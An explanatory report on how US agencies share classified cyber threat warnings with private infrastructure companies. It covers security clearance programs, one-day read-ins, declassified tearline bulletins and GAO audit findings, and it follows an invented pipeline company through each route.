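# Security clearances for private-sector executives and the sharing of classified threat intelligence

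## How does secret threat intelligence reach a private company?

US intelligence agencies watch foreign hacking groups and sometimes learn that a group working for a foreign government plans to break into a private company, such as a pipeline operator, or has already done so. Private firms own most of the country's critical infrastructure, the 16 sectors (including energy, finance and communications) that US policy treats as vital, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit. To protect those sectors, the government has to warn people who do not work for it. Some of the warnings are classified, meaning that officials have judged that their release would harm national security, and most company staff are not allowed to see them.

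Secret threat intelligence can reach a company through an employee with a security clearance. After a background investigation, an agency decides that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. People usually get clearances through a government job or contract, but the head of security at an electric utility can hold one too. Clearances also matter to companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because a foreign state that copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run the model itself.

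The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a clearance program for infrastructure companies, but the "vast majority" of what it shares with the private sector is unclassified, according to its *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure* (2018). Robert Knake (2019), then at the Council on Foreign Relations, testified to Congress that existing DHS sharing programs, commercial security products and industry's own sharing groups together meet the needs of most companies. But in *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector*, he argued that critical infrastructure companies cannot hold off hostile states without federal help, and that the government should build a classified network to reach the ones that matter most to the economy. The amount of classified material shared is probably a poor guide to its value, since the warnings an agency guards most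 closely may be ones that no commercial vendor has.

### Why a warning becomes secret

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the rules for classifying information, and federal regulations still cited it in mid-2026. An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it falls into one of eight listed categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage that its release would do. The level depends on the expected damage to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Some intelligence carries further controls. *Acronyms and Definitions*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines sensitive compartmented information (SCI) as intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes. The Director of National Intelligence sets up separate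 access systems for SCI.

"Intelligence sources or methods" is the category that matters most for hacking warnings, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a US agency can read the email of an officer in a foreign military hacking unit. One Monday it learns that the unit will try to break into the network of a gas company, Corvane Pipeline, within two weeks. The unit plans to use a maintenance contractor's stolen password to get in through a particular brand of remote-access gateway, connecting from a server at a particular internet address.

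Hardly anything in that message is sensitive in itself, but the agency needs to hide the mailbox it came from. If Corvane blocks the address the day before the unit first uses it, the unit's officers will wonder who knew, and only a handful of people received the message. They will close the mailbox, and the agency will lose every later warning from it, including warnings about other companies. So the agency writes a Top Secret report with everything in it and a Secret version that leaves out the mailbox.

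Officials can also classify information on other grounds. If an allied service had supplied the message in confidence, it would count as foreign government information, and Obama's order tells officials to presume that unauthorized disclosure of such information damages national security. Infrastructure weaknesses that bear on national security are a separate category, so a report on a flaw in the pipeline network could qualify even if there were no spy to protect. Officials with significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and those with significant doubt about the level should choose the lower one. But an official who cannot settle on an earlier declassification date marks the information for ten years and can extend that to 25, while Corvane's window is two weeks.

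### Clearing a person and clearing a company

Under the order, a person must meet three conditions before seeing classified information. An agency head or their delegate must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need to know the information. Agencies decide eligibility based on a background investigation, under *Executive Order 12968, Access to Classified Information*. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance therefore may not read a particular classified document, such as the Corvane report, without a need to know what it contains.

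The need-to-know requirement fits private companies poorly. Obama's executive order defines it as a determination within the executive branch that the recipient requires specific information to perform or assist in a governmental function. The eCFR definition for contractors ties it to work on a classified contract or program, but Corvane has no such contract and mainly wants to protect its own gas. An agency can still find a need to know by treating the protection of critical infrastructure as a government function in which Corvane assists. The order leaves room for that reading because it includes private firms in critical infrastructure, along with state governments and police forces, among the possible recipients when one agency passes on another's secrets. The agency still makes the decision, and Corvane cannot create a need to know by pointing out that it is the target.

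The government clears people and companies separately. A personnel clearance is a finding that an individual is eligible to see classified information up to a given level, and a facility clearance is the equivalent finding about a company. Under the contractor rules in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company must exist under US law (or that of a recognized tribe), have a record of lawful dealing and be free of foreign ownership or influence that would make access unwise. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for preventing insider threats must also hold clearances. A company cannot apply on its own behalf. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, on the ground that it needs access for a legitimate government purpose.

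Even a facility clearance does not let a company keep classified material on its premises, because the government approves safes, rooms and computers separately. DHS clears people at infrastructure firms who neither work for the government nor hold contracts with it, so Corvane's head of security could have a valid clearance while Corvane has nowhere it can lawfully store a classified document. She could read the report in a government office but would have to leave it there.

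### Four routes

The warning can reach Corvane only if somebody knows that it is about Corvane. Intelligence agencies may conceal the names of US persons in their reports, and a US corporation counts as one. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, told GAO that they have had difficulty getting agencies to name the transport companies that classified reports describe as targets. In the invented case, a TSA analyst might hold a Secret report about "a US pipeline company" and not know which company to warn.

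A company can read a classified report through an employee who has a clearance. Since 2006, DHS has run a program to clear infrastructure owners, operators and industry representatives, whom nominators sponsor for Secret clearances. Corvane's head of security goes to a federal office, reads the Secret version and learns nearly everything, including the unit, the two weeks, the gateway, the stolen password and the address. Her engineers have no clearance, so she may not tell them what she read. She also may not type the address into the company firewall, because that would put classified data on an unapproved system. She can order a reset of every contractor's password that evening and call it routine. A company with no cleared employee cannot see the Secret version at all. Transportation Department officials told GAO that only companies with cleared staff may attend certain classified agency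 briefings.

An agency can also give someone without a full clearance a "one-day clearance" to hear specified secrets at a single briefing. Obama separately allowed emergency disclosure to people who are not otherwise eligible, when there is an imminent threat to life or when it is necessary to defend the homeland, and told agencies to disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. The information stays classified afterwards. In an hour-long briefing, Corvane's chief executive might hear that a named foreign unit is targeting his company through its contractors' remote logins. That gives him reason to spend money and call in his security staff. But if the briefers withheld the address and the name of the gateway, he cannot tell his staff where to look, and even if he had those details, he would not be allowed to repeat them.

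The agency can instead rewrite the report. Whenever practicable, officials must either move the secret parts into a separate addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible classification, which intelligence officers call a tearline. Here the tearline might be an unclassified bulletin telling every pipeline company that state-backed hackers are using stolen contractor passwords to get in through remote-access gateways, and that companies should reset the passwords and require a second proof of identity. Anyone at Corvane can read it, forward it and act on it. But the bulletin leaves out Corvane's name, the date and probably the address, since any of them could lead the unit back to its own message. Corvane therefore does not learn that it is the company in trouble.

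The last possibility is for a machine, or a contractor with its own clearance, to use the secret on the company's behalf. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that works with infrastructure companies, ran a service that compared activity on participants' networks with classified and unclassified indicators, which are technical traces of an attack such as an internet address or a file signature. By the time of the 2023 audit, CISA had stopped adding classified indicators, and it told GAO it planned to retire the service. If Corvane uses a similar service, a filter drops the connection from the address in the intercepted message. Corvane's staff learn at most that a system blocked something. Nobody resets the contractor's password, and if the unit tries again from another server, the filter has no basis for stopping it. The block may also tip off the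 unit, just as a block by Corvane's own firewall would have.

An agency can use more than one of these. Corvane would probably do best if the filter protected it for a few days while the bulletin went out, because the bulletin gives its head of security a reason she can state openly for the password reset she already knows is urgent.

### When a true warning is no use

Intelligence is actionable when it is specific, timely and shareable enough for the recipient to change a defense because of it. An accurate warning may still not be specific, timely or shareable enough. GAO collected examples by interviewing 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, most of them industry groups. The examples are concrete, but they are complaints from people in the system and include no measure of the harm that followed.

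Officials from one sector's coordinating council, a body through which companies deal with the government, said that federal threat information can lack detail. They wanted bulletins and briefings to include indicators, and they wanted to know how to use the information. But in February 2023, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and others released an advisory on North Korean ransomware that was detailed enough for a competent defender to start searching the same day. It gave two malicious domain names, the software flaws the attackers exploited, and signatures for finding their tools.

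Some warnings come too late. In March 2022 the FBI issued a notice about attacks on election officials in October 2021, and a coordinating council said the information would have been more useful closer to the time. Health officials said that CISA and the FBI may take weeks to alert them to an incident in their sector.

Agencies also restrict plenty of unclassified material, with markings such as For Official Use Only, and one council said that US infrastructure companies with operations abroad cannot always get it. Whether a warning is useful also depends on the company's capacity to act on it. Representatives of one outside body described a sector where companies often have 10 to 15 employees and few or no cybersecurity staff. A large bank could block a reported internet address within minutes, while the same report may go unread at a firm of that size. A warning can also be useless to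 a company that is well prepared. If Corvane already demands a second proof of identity from every contractor, the bulletin changes nothing there.

These requirements conflict, so a better-written bulletin cannot fully meet them all. Corvane's name, the date and the address make the warning specific but would also expose the mailbox. An agency that wants to share the warning more widely has to remove some of these details or get permission to keep them, and either takes time. If officials spend ten of the fourteen days agreeing on the wording, Corvane has four left to find and reset every contractor's password.

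## How does an infrastructure executive get a clearance, and how long does it take?

Corvane's head of security could read the Secret report only because she already had a clearance. Someone in her position can get one through DHS's Private Sector Clearance Program, but a federal official has to nominate her, and a senior DHS official has to approve the nomination before anyone investigates her background. DHS authorized between 129 and 506 clearances a year for company staff from 2017 to 2024. The inspectors general who publish the counts leave out processing times, so it is harder to establish how long the clearances took. The FBI clears far fewer company staff than DHS, and seven of its 19 applications from 2024 were apparently still undecided in December 2025.

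### From nomination to decision

The program accepts only people whose jobs include protecting critical infrastructure. DHS described them in 2018 as experts with specialized knowledge that the department lacks. Chief executives and heads of security can qualify. The nomination can come from an official at the agency responsible for the company's sector, a DHS liaison to that sector, a Protective Security Advisor (DHS field staff who advise infrastructure owners), or another official whom DHS designates. In 2018 DHS also let the managers of its cybersecurity programs nominate people.

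The nominator and the nominee fill in DHS Form 9014 together. They list the nominee's employer and sector, the level of clearance she wants and whether she is a US citizen. They also write a justification that covers her job title, responsibilities, association memberships and any earlier clearance. The form leaves out her Social Security number and her date and place of birth because DHS wants to collect those only from people it has agreed to sponsor.

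The form then goes to the program's administrator, who logs it and passes it up for approval. In 2018 the assistant secretary for infrastructure protection or the one for cybersecurity decided whether to approve it, depending on which side of the department had made the nomination. If the assistant secretary refuses or wants more justification, the form goes back to the nominator, who tells the nominee. At this stage DHS is deciding only whether the nominee has a good enough reason to see classified information, and it has not yet looked into her background.

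Once DHS approves the nomination, a security specialist phones her for the missing personal details and enters them in the government's online investigation system. She logs in and completes Standard Form 86, the long questionnaire for national security positions. She also has to send paper and electronic copies of signature pages, fingerprint cards and a form that lets investigators pull her credit reports. The investigation cannot begin until this package is complete, so the wait depends partly on how quickly she submits it.

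In 2018 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, handled the investigations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, has since taken on background investigations for much of the government. The DHS Office of the Chief Security Officer evaluates the results and emails its decision to the nominee and the sponsoring office, which never sees the investigation file. The nominee must still sign the nondisclosure agreement before she can read any classified material.

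DHS mentions no charge to the nominee or her employer, which suggests that the government pays for the investigation and the company spends only staff time.

A clearance does not automatically move with her to a new job. Form 9014 lists five kinds of submission: a first application, a change of company, a periodic reinvestigation, the reinstatement of an old clearance, and reciprocity, where DHS accepts a clearance another agency has granted. If she leaves Corvane for another pipeline operator, somebody has to file a change of company, which again requires a justification and an assistant secretary's signature. Corvane loses its only reader of classified reports and has to start again with a new nomination, unless her successor already holds a clearance from earlier work.

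### The law behind the program

The program dates from 2006, before most of the law that now supports it. In 2010 Obama signed Executive Order 13549, which set common standards for giving state, local, tribal and private-sector personnel access to classified information and authorized DHS to clear them. In 2013, in section 4 of Executive Order 13636, he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to speed up clearances for staff at critical infrastructure companies, with priority for the infrastructure where an attack could do catastrophic damage. That order set no deadline for individual cases.

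Congress added 6 U.S.C. 662 in December 2014. The statute, which Counsel Stack's *Clearances* reproduces with its later amendments, requires the Secretary to make "the process of application" available to appropriate people at critical infrastructure companies, sector coordinating councils and the groups through which companies share threat information. It guarantees a chance to apply but not a clearance. It also covers "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate," which could include staff at companies outside the 16 sectors, such as AI developers.

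Executive Order 13691 followed in 2015 and is the authority for the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, whose rules are in 32 CFR 117.22. According to FindLaw's *DHS CCIPP*, a copy of that rule current to January 2025, the DHS Secretary may decide who is eligible for a clearance and manage the sharing of relevant classified information with certain private partners to improve cybersecurity. Under this program, DHS oversees security itself and takes on duties similar to those of a contractor's security officer, while the company must cooperate with the department's security officials. That could suit a company like Corvane, which would otherwise need its own security office just to read an occasional classified warning. But DHS removed references to this program from Form 9014 in 2018, so an individual clearance probably does not by itself bring the holder's company into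 it.

In 2023 DHS discovered that TSA and CISA had been granting clearances to company staff without the authority to do so, according to GAO's *Surface Transportation Threats* (2024), a study of pipelines, railroads, public transit and buses. The 2010 order had given that authority to the department, and the Secretary had delegated it only to the Chief Security Officer. On August 8, 2023, the Chief Security Officer told both agencies to stop. They could still open applications and recommend a decision, but headquarters would make the final one.

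The procedure looked the same as before to company applicants. The Chief Security Officer promised to limit the disruption for people the wrong office had cleared, and planned to ask for authority to let TSA and CISA again grant clearances up to Secret. In October 2023, officials at the two agencies did not know when that request would be made.

### Wrong ideas about sponsors, caps and eligible staff

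Executives can apply for a clearance only if they and the officials they deal with know how the process works, and in surface transportation many did not. In a 2021 defense law, Congress told DHS to open the application process to surface transportation companies and told GAO to check. In an audit that ran from November 2022 to February 2024, GAO interviewed 15 field intelligence officers from TSA and DHS, along with TSA inspectors and 15 owners and operators, in six areas with higher-risk transport systems, including Houston and Chicago. It also spoke to five trade associations. The sample was small, and GAO cautioned that the findings do not generalize, but they are still good evidence of confusion because the auditors compared what people told them with the agencies' written policies.

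The first misunderstanding was about who sponsors a transport company's staff. CISA officials said TSA was mainly responsible because it is the lead agency for sharing information with those companies. Nearly half of the TSA field staff said they would send an interested company to the right TSA office. Others sent companies to CISA, as did some DHS intelligence officers. One TSA inspector told GAO that he referred companies to the local TSA intelligence officer, who referred them to CISA. CISA officials also believed the DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis was going to stop sponsoring company staff and sponsor only state and local officials. The department's security office said this was untrue.

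Some of this confusion is understandable, because more than one agency may be able to sponsor a clearance. After the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, TSA required higher-risk pipeline and rail operators to report cyber incidents to CISA, which could also make some of their staff eligible for a clearance through CISA. The FBI had sponsored company staff who worked with its terrorism task forces, the Defense Department had sponsored freight railroads that carry military supplies, and pipeline operators reported sponsorship by the Energy Department. Corvane's head of security might therefore have four or five possible sponsors, and she would need to explain her need to know differently to each.

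Two TSA inspectors, two operators and one trade association told GAO that TSA limited, or had once limited, the number of clearances, but headquarters officials at TSA and CISA said neither agency had a maximum. The written policies tell officials to keep clearances to the "minimum necessary" for the mission, and TSA considers each applicant's need to know based on the applicant's role and company. An inspector who had watched a company's third application fail might conclude that the limit was two, and a company that believes in such a limit will probably not nominate a third person.

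The last misunderstanding was that only top leaders, such as the chief executive, could apply. One national association and one operator believed this, and TSA officials had encountered the same belief among other companies. The officials told GAO that TSA does not require a leadership position. This mistake could matter more than the others, because a head of security is more likely than a chief executive to see at once which contractor accounts are at risk.

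GAO concluded that these misunderstandings may have kept some companies from applying. It had no count of those companies, and a few may have had little need for a clearance anyway. DHS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which asked the agencies to give staff and companies accurate information. According to GAO's later tracking, TSA finished its part in July 2025, with standard procedures, a staff webinar and a fact sheet for companies that covers caps and eligible employees. CISA had also written a fact sheet but had emailed it only once, so newer staff might never see it. In June 2025 the Office of Intelligence and Analysis was still reviewing its procedures and expected to finish by February 2026.

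### How many clearances the agencies grant

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires inspectors general, the government's internal auditors, to report every two years on how agencies share information about cyber threats. Their reports must include how many clearances agencies authorized for sharing this information with private companies. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC OIG) compiles the results.

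| Year | DHS | Justice Department (FBI) | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 129 | 4 | counted, but number not given |
| 2018 | 155 | 12 | counted, but number not given |
| 2019 | 200 | 37 | none expressly for this purpose |
| 2020 | 274 | 24 | none expressly for this purpose |
| 2021 | 236 | 39 | 32 active |
| 2022 | 506 | 31 | 67 active |
| 2023 | 256 | 12 | some active, number not given |
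| 2024 | 396 | 19, of which 7 undecided | some active, number not given |

The DHS column adds up to 2,152 clearances over eight years, but that is not the number of company staff who hold one today. It leaves out everyone DHS cleared between 2006 and 2016, and it includes people who have since retired or changed jobs. It may also count some people twice, if DHS treats a reinvestigation or a change of company as a new authorization. The reports do not explain how DHS counts those cases.

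The Energy Department's figures are the least useful. Its way of reporting changed almost every time, so a reader cannot tell whether it clears more pipeline and power company staff than it did eight years ago. IC OIG's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2019) reports that the department authorized and counted clearances for company staff in 2017 and 2018, but gives no number. The department shared no classified threat information with companies in those years, and cleared some people only because their roles might bring them into contact with sensitive material. IC OIG's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2021) records no clearances that the department authorized expressly for sharing such information. IC OIG's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity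 Information Sharing Act* (2023) gives a number of active clearances, which cannot be added to the DHS figures because those count new authorizations. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) notes only that the department "maintained active security clearances."

Other agencies rely on clearances that someone else granted. The Treasury authorized no clearances itself, but it has held classified meetings with finance officials who already had them, mostly through the DHS program. The Defense Department authorized none expressly for sharing threat information, though two of its components shared classified threat information with defense contractors in 2017 and 2018, and auditors confirmed that 83 of those contractors had the right clearances. The Commerce Department authorized none and shared no classified threat information with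 companies. In the 2025 report, IC OIG listed the Office of the Director of National Intelligence among the agencies that had authorized clearances, but described only cleared personnel who supported its work with private partners, and gave no number.

DHS also cannot break down its total by industry in the way Congress would need. DHS and CISA officials told GAO that they could not separate surface transportation applicants from other non-federal applicants in their data. TSA could count the applications it opened itself. It opened between 34 and 50 in each fiscal year from 2018 to 2023, except 2022, when it opened 124.

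TSA officials gave GAO two reasons for that jump. After the Colonial attack, TSA had ordered certain operators to name at least two cybersecurity coordinators who were eligible for a clearance, and many of those coordinators later applied. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had also made companies more interested in classified reports about state-backed threats. Total DHS authorizations more than doubled, from 236 in 2021 to 506 in 2022. TSA's extra applications, between 74 and 90, could account for at most about a third of that rise, so other sectors were probably applying more too.

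Authorizations halved in 2023. The surge of interest may have passed, or the August order to TSA and CISA may have slowed decisions late in the year. The counts are too coarse to show which. The order to name coordinators and the war both seem to have raised the numbers quickly, which suggests that DHS could process more people when companies had a reason to ask.

### How long it takes

None of these counts measures how many days an applicant waited, and DHS gave no durations in its 2018 description of the program. Even a good official figure could understate the wait, because agencies may start counting late. GAO, for instance, treats an application as initiated when the sponsoring office submits the applicant's information for processing. By then Corvane's head of security has already found a sponsor and persuaded an official that she has a reason to see classified information. If she started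 with the wrong agency, she may also have lost weeks.

In fiscal year 2012, 59 percent of the executive branch agencies that GAO reviewed met the official time goals for first-time Top Secret clearances, but in fiscal year 2016 only 10 percent did. A backlog of investigations at OPM also held down the number of new clearances in 2016. These government-wide figures do not fit her case well, because they are a decade old and concern Top Secret clearances, whereas DHS nominates company staff for Secret.

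The most recent evidence on company staff comes from a footnote. IC OIG reported that the FBI had authorized 19 private-sector clearances in 2024, then noted that seven of the 19 were still under investigation and undecided. At least those seven had therefore not been authorized, and the FBI's figures for earlier years may also include unfinished applications. The inspectors general signed the report in mid-December 2025. If the footnote was current then, each of the seven applicants had been waiting at least 49 weeks. If the auditors collected the number earlier in the year, the minimum is shorter.

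Those figures allow a rough timeline for Corvane. Suppose the FBI opens an application for its head of security on December 2, 2024, and hers is one of the seven. On December 15, 2025, after 54 weeks, she has no decision. Suppose, generously, that the FBI clears her on January 2, 2026, and she signs the nondisclosure agreement the same day. She then has to wait for a classified briefing. In GAO's study, nine of the 15 field intelligence officers had rarely or never shared classified information with transport companies between 2018 and 2023. Five others had done so, at frequencies ranging from monthly to twice a year. If her local officer briefs companies every month, she hears her first classified briefing by early February 2026. If he does so twice a year, she may wait until early July. On those two schedules, her first briefing comes 14 to 19 months after the FBI opens her application.

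This timeline describes a slow case, and it combines FBI applications with the practices of TSA and DHS officers. Twelve of the 19 FBI applicants were no longer waiting, and some may have had an answer within weeks. The FBI can also give company staff short-term access to classified information after an abbreviated investigation, which would avoid most of the wait. Still, the timeline shows that a nomination made after a warning arrives is very unlikely to help. Corvane had two weeks, and even if the FBI had cleared its head of security overnight, a monthly briefing could easily have come too late.

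Fourteen of the 15 field intelligence officers and 11 of the 15 operators told GAO that clearances for company staff were useful, although most of them rarely shared or received anything classified. Several said they valued clearances for emergencies, when an officer with urgent classified information could call in someone already cleared to hear it. For this to work at Corvane, someone must have nominated its head of security long before the foreign unit chose its target, and she must still work there when the officer calls.

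## What does a company gain from a one-day clearance or a classified briefing?

An agency that urgently wants to warn people who have no clearance can clear them for a single day. The FBI did this in April 2013, while hackers were repeatedly knocking the websites of large American banks offline. It gave temporary clearances to scores of bank security officers and executives and brought them to more than 40 of its field offices for a classified video conference. Richard McFeely, who oversaw the FBI's criminal and cyber cases, told a Reuters event the next month that the conference covered "who was behind the keyboards" (Reuters, in Carrier Management).

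### The bank briefings of April 2013

By then the attacks were about seven months old. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) entry *Denial of service attacks against U.S. banks in 2012–2013* dates the first outages to September 2012, when the websites of Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and others failed at the same time. The attackers had flooded the banks' servers with junk traffic, which kept customers out. A group called the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility and said it was retaliating for an online film that mocked the founder of Islam. Schwartz's *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign* (2013) reports that US officials accused the group of being a front for Iran. The group usually hit a handful of the biggest banks each week and often announced the attacks in advance.

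SecurityWeek's *FBI Promises More Cooperation with Banks During DDoS Investigations* reported that in early May 2013 the group declared a pause so that supporters of the hacking movement Anonymous could run their own campaign. The bankers therefore heard the FBI's secret account about seven months after the first outages and at most about five weeks before the attackers chose to pause.

McFeely would not tell reporters what the banks had heard, or even whether Iran was responsible. His phrase about keyboards suggests that the FBI had identified the attackers, perhaps by name. In 2016 the Justice Department indicted seven Iranians linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But a name does not help an engineer filter junk traffic. The attackers had planted their tools on thousands of poorly maintained websites, and the addresses of those machines were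 much more useful for stopping the attacks. The FBI and DHS had already given 129 other countries a list of about 130,000 internet addresses used in the attacks, and some of those countries had cleaned infected computers as a result. The banks could also see the attacking addresses in their own traffic.

Knowing who was responsible could still have helped a bank plan. Criminals who flood a website often want a ransom, and may move on if the bank seems unlikely to pay. US intelligence reportedly saw these attacks as a government's retaliation for sanctions, which might continue for as long as the dispute lasted. A bank that believed this would have reason to buy permanent protection instead of renting extra capacity for a few weeks. The FBI has not published evidence that a bank made such a decision because of the briefing.

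McFeely presented the one-day clearances as part of a wider effort to talk to victims, and described no formal bargain with the banks. Some victims feared that cooperating with the government would expose them to investors and the press. The FBI wanted companies to be more open about what they had lost, and McFeely admitted that it had been "terrible" at telling targeted companies how its investigations were going. He thought the FBI would need more than briefings to win companies over, including dramatic gestures such as arresting foreign hackers. He said some defense contractors were reluctant to share information even after agents contacted them about a breach.

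Some members of Congress wanted to protect companies from lawsuits if they shared attack data with law enforcement. Schwartz took the briefings as a sign that the two sides were already sharing information. That seems too generous, because in the briefings the FBI gave information to the banks, and McFeely was complaining about how little it got back.

### The legal basis for a single day

The news reports do not name the legal authority the FBI used. The usual conditions for access are eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, and they apply to someone attending a single classified briefing as much as to someone with a permanent clearance.

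An agency granting a one-day clearance saves time mainly on determining eligibility. It can run a shorter investigation and limit the access that follows, as the FBI has done with other company staff. Signing the nondisclosure agreement takes a few minutes, but the duty of secrecy continues after the clearance ends. To establish a need to know, the FBI would have had to accept that a bank defending its own website was helping with a government function. That is easier to argue for a bank than for most companies because finance counts as critical infrastructure.

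Obama's provision for emergency disclosure fits the bank case badly, because customers who could not log in to their accounts were in no physical danger and the campaign was months old. The FBI also said it had issued clearances, which suggests that it quickly decided each person's eligibility instead of skipping that step.

His order to speed up infrastructure clearances, issued two months before the briefings, gave the FBI political encouragement but concerned the ordinary DHS process. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which told agencies to write procedures for sharing classified indicators promptly with company representatives. The procedures issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and its partner departments limit this sharing to representatives with "appropriate security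 clearances." The law therefore gives agencies a reason to brief cleared people, but the government still has to clear them first, whether for a day or for years.

### Read-ins for the water sector

Intelligence officials used one-day clearances again after a pro-Russian group, the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, began tampering with water systems in late 2023. CISA and ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which combined intelligence about hackers from across the government, brought together water utilities from large cities and rural areas, equipment makers, trade associations and government agencies. They gave the industry participants "one-time read-ins" so that officials could describe the threat at a classified level. Dana Madsen, then the center's deputy director, described the episode on a 2024 conference panel published by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

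The industry participants also told the government which weaknesses an attacker could realistically exploit, and how utilities have to keep water affordable while paying for new requirements such as removing certain long-lasting chemicals. Madsen said this helped intelligence analysts write reports that were more useful to the Environmental Protection Agency, the sector risk management agency for water. In this respect the meeting worked better than the bank briefings, since McFeely mentioned nothing that the banks had told the FBI.

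The secrets themselves were probably less important to the utilities. According to Madsen, the group scans the internet for control screens with default passwords or unpatched software, gets into whatever it finds, and changes settings at random. It has made tanks overflow or caused wastewater spills several times. A utility can protect itself by changing the password and taking the screen off the open internet, and its staff don't need a clearance to learn that. The center also published an unclassified account of the attacks.

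Madsen thought the utilities lacked the belief that anyone would bother to attack them. He wanted rural operators in particular to understand that hackers might hit them simply because they were connected to the internet. A classified meeting may be a good way to convince the people who attend, but the public version would have to convince any utility that wasn't invited.

### The monthly briefings and the center that ran them

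The same center also offered monthly briefings at the Secret level for cleared owners and operators of infrastructure, as well as state and local officials, according to ODNI's *Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative*, a web page for companies. Company staff could attend by secure video at fusion centers, which are state and local offices where police and federal agencies share intelligence. Specialists from DHS and CISA took part. The briefings gave classified context for public cybersecurity alerts, to help companies decide which to deal with first.

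Lauren Goldman, the center's head of analysis, explained the motive on the Cyber Focus podcast episode *Integrating Intelligence* (2025). She said a lot of good Secret-level intelligence was not always "getting out to the edge." The edge here presumably means the people who run the equipment, most of whom never visit an intelligence agency.

Monthly briefings can be too slow for an urgent warning. In the invented case of Corvane Pipeline, the attack was due within two weeks. If the warning could arrive on any day of the month, the chance of a briefing within those two weeks is a little under 50 percent. Officials would also have to choose to mention the threat, and Corvane would have to send someone to the briefing.

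Other classified meetings covered more topics in less depth. CISA's *Cross Sector Classified Intelligence Forum Agenda* (2023) schedules three hours on one July morning for material from the National Counterterrorism Center, CISA and two other centers, one of which also handled terrorism. If the four had equal time, each had at most 45 minutes to address people from every kind of infrastructure. A pipeline company could learn about general trends from such a session, but it would be unlikely to hear anything about its own network.

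In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, decided to break up the cyber center as part of a plan to halve ODNI. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan called the center redundant because the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the intelligence agencies, already monitored cyber threats. ODNI planned to move the center's core functions to the council and another directorate, and expected to save about $10 million a year, out of at least $700 million for the whole plan. The fact sheet does not mention the monthly briefings.

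Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) quoted current and former officials who objected because they considered the center critical for sharing cyber information inside the government and with allies. Several foreign partners had pulled back from sharing with the United States, partly because they no longer knew whom to call. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, predicted that the monthly briefings would be "scaled back if not terminated" and noted that three of the center's senior leaders had already left that year. Congress had funded the center but had never written it into law, so members had few ways to save it.

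The cyber center appears to be gone. ODNI's website, which has news as recent as August 12, 2026, does not include it in the list of the office's centers and directorates. ODNI has archived the page that invited cleared staff to the monthly briefings. An undated ODNI job notice gives the task of building partnerships with industry to a cyber official who works with the National Intelligence Council, and does not mention briefings for infrastructure companies.

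The council has since lost staff too. In June 2026, the acting director, Bill Pulte, fired six ODNI employees and sent 45 back to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* put the agency's total losses that summer at about 200, which left it with little more than half of the 2,000 people it had at the start of 2025. About 20 of the council's staff had left or lost their posts, and its top official was on administrative leave.

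The monthly briefings have probably ended, at least in the form the center gave them, though the evidence is indirect. DHS or CISA could hold similar sessions at the same fusion centers at little expense, since the video links and the cleared audience already exist. But a security officer who got her clearance to attend the briefings now has no obvious place on ODNI's website to ask about the next one.

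### What she cannot do with what she hears

A cleared security officer who finds a briefing still faces strict limits on what she can do afterwards. Notes that record classified information are also classified, so she has to rely on memory unless her company has approved storage. She might remember one internet address or the name of a piece of software, but not a list like the 130,000 addresses from the bank attacks.

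An executive who receives a one-day clearance or a classified briefing still may not share the information with uncleared colleagues or enter a secret indicator into company systems, even to search old records for a suspicious address.

Getting to the briefing also takes time. The FBI used more than 40 offices so that bankers would not all have to fly to Washington, and fusion centers shorten the trip for many people. But a company far from the nearest center might give up most of a working day for an hour of general background. The absence is worse during a fast-moving threat, when the officer might otherwise be defending her network.

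One-day clearances also make it hard to follow up after the briefing. If the hackers move to a new server the following week, the agency cannot tell the bank executive the new address unless it has an unclassified version or clears him again. He cannot call to check whether something odd in his own records matches what he heard. People with lasting clearances can come back for another briefing, though it may be weeks away.

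Companies with no cleared staff miss many of these meetings. The monthly briefings were open only to people with a Secret clearance, and Transportation Department officials told GAO that some other agencies' briefings had a similar restriction. The FBI, the Defense Department, TSA and the Coast Guard also put some threat reports on classified computer systems, which most company offices do not have. All 14 agencies that GAO studied hold threat briefings, but some of these briefings are unclassified. For instance, CISA and the FBI held a conference call with infrastructure companies in March 2022 about possible Russian attacks, and the Energy Department published a briefing in November 2022 on threats to renewable power.

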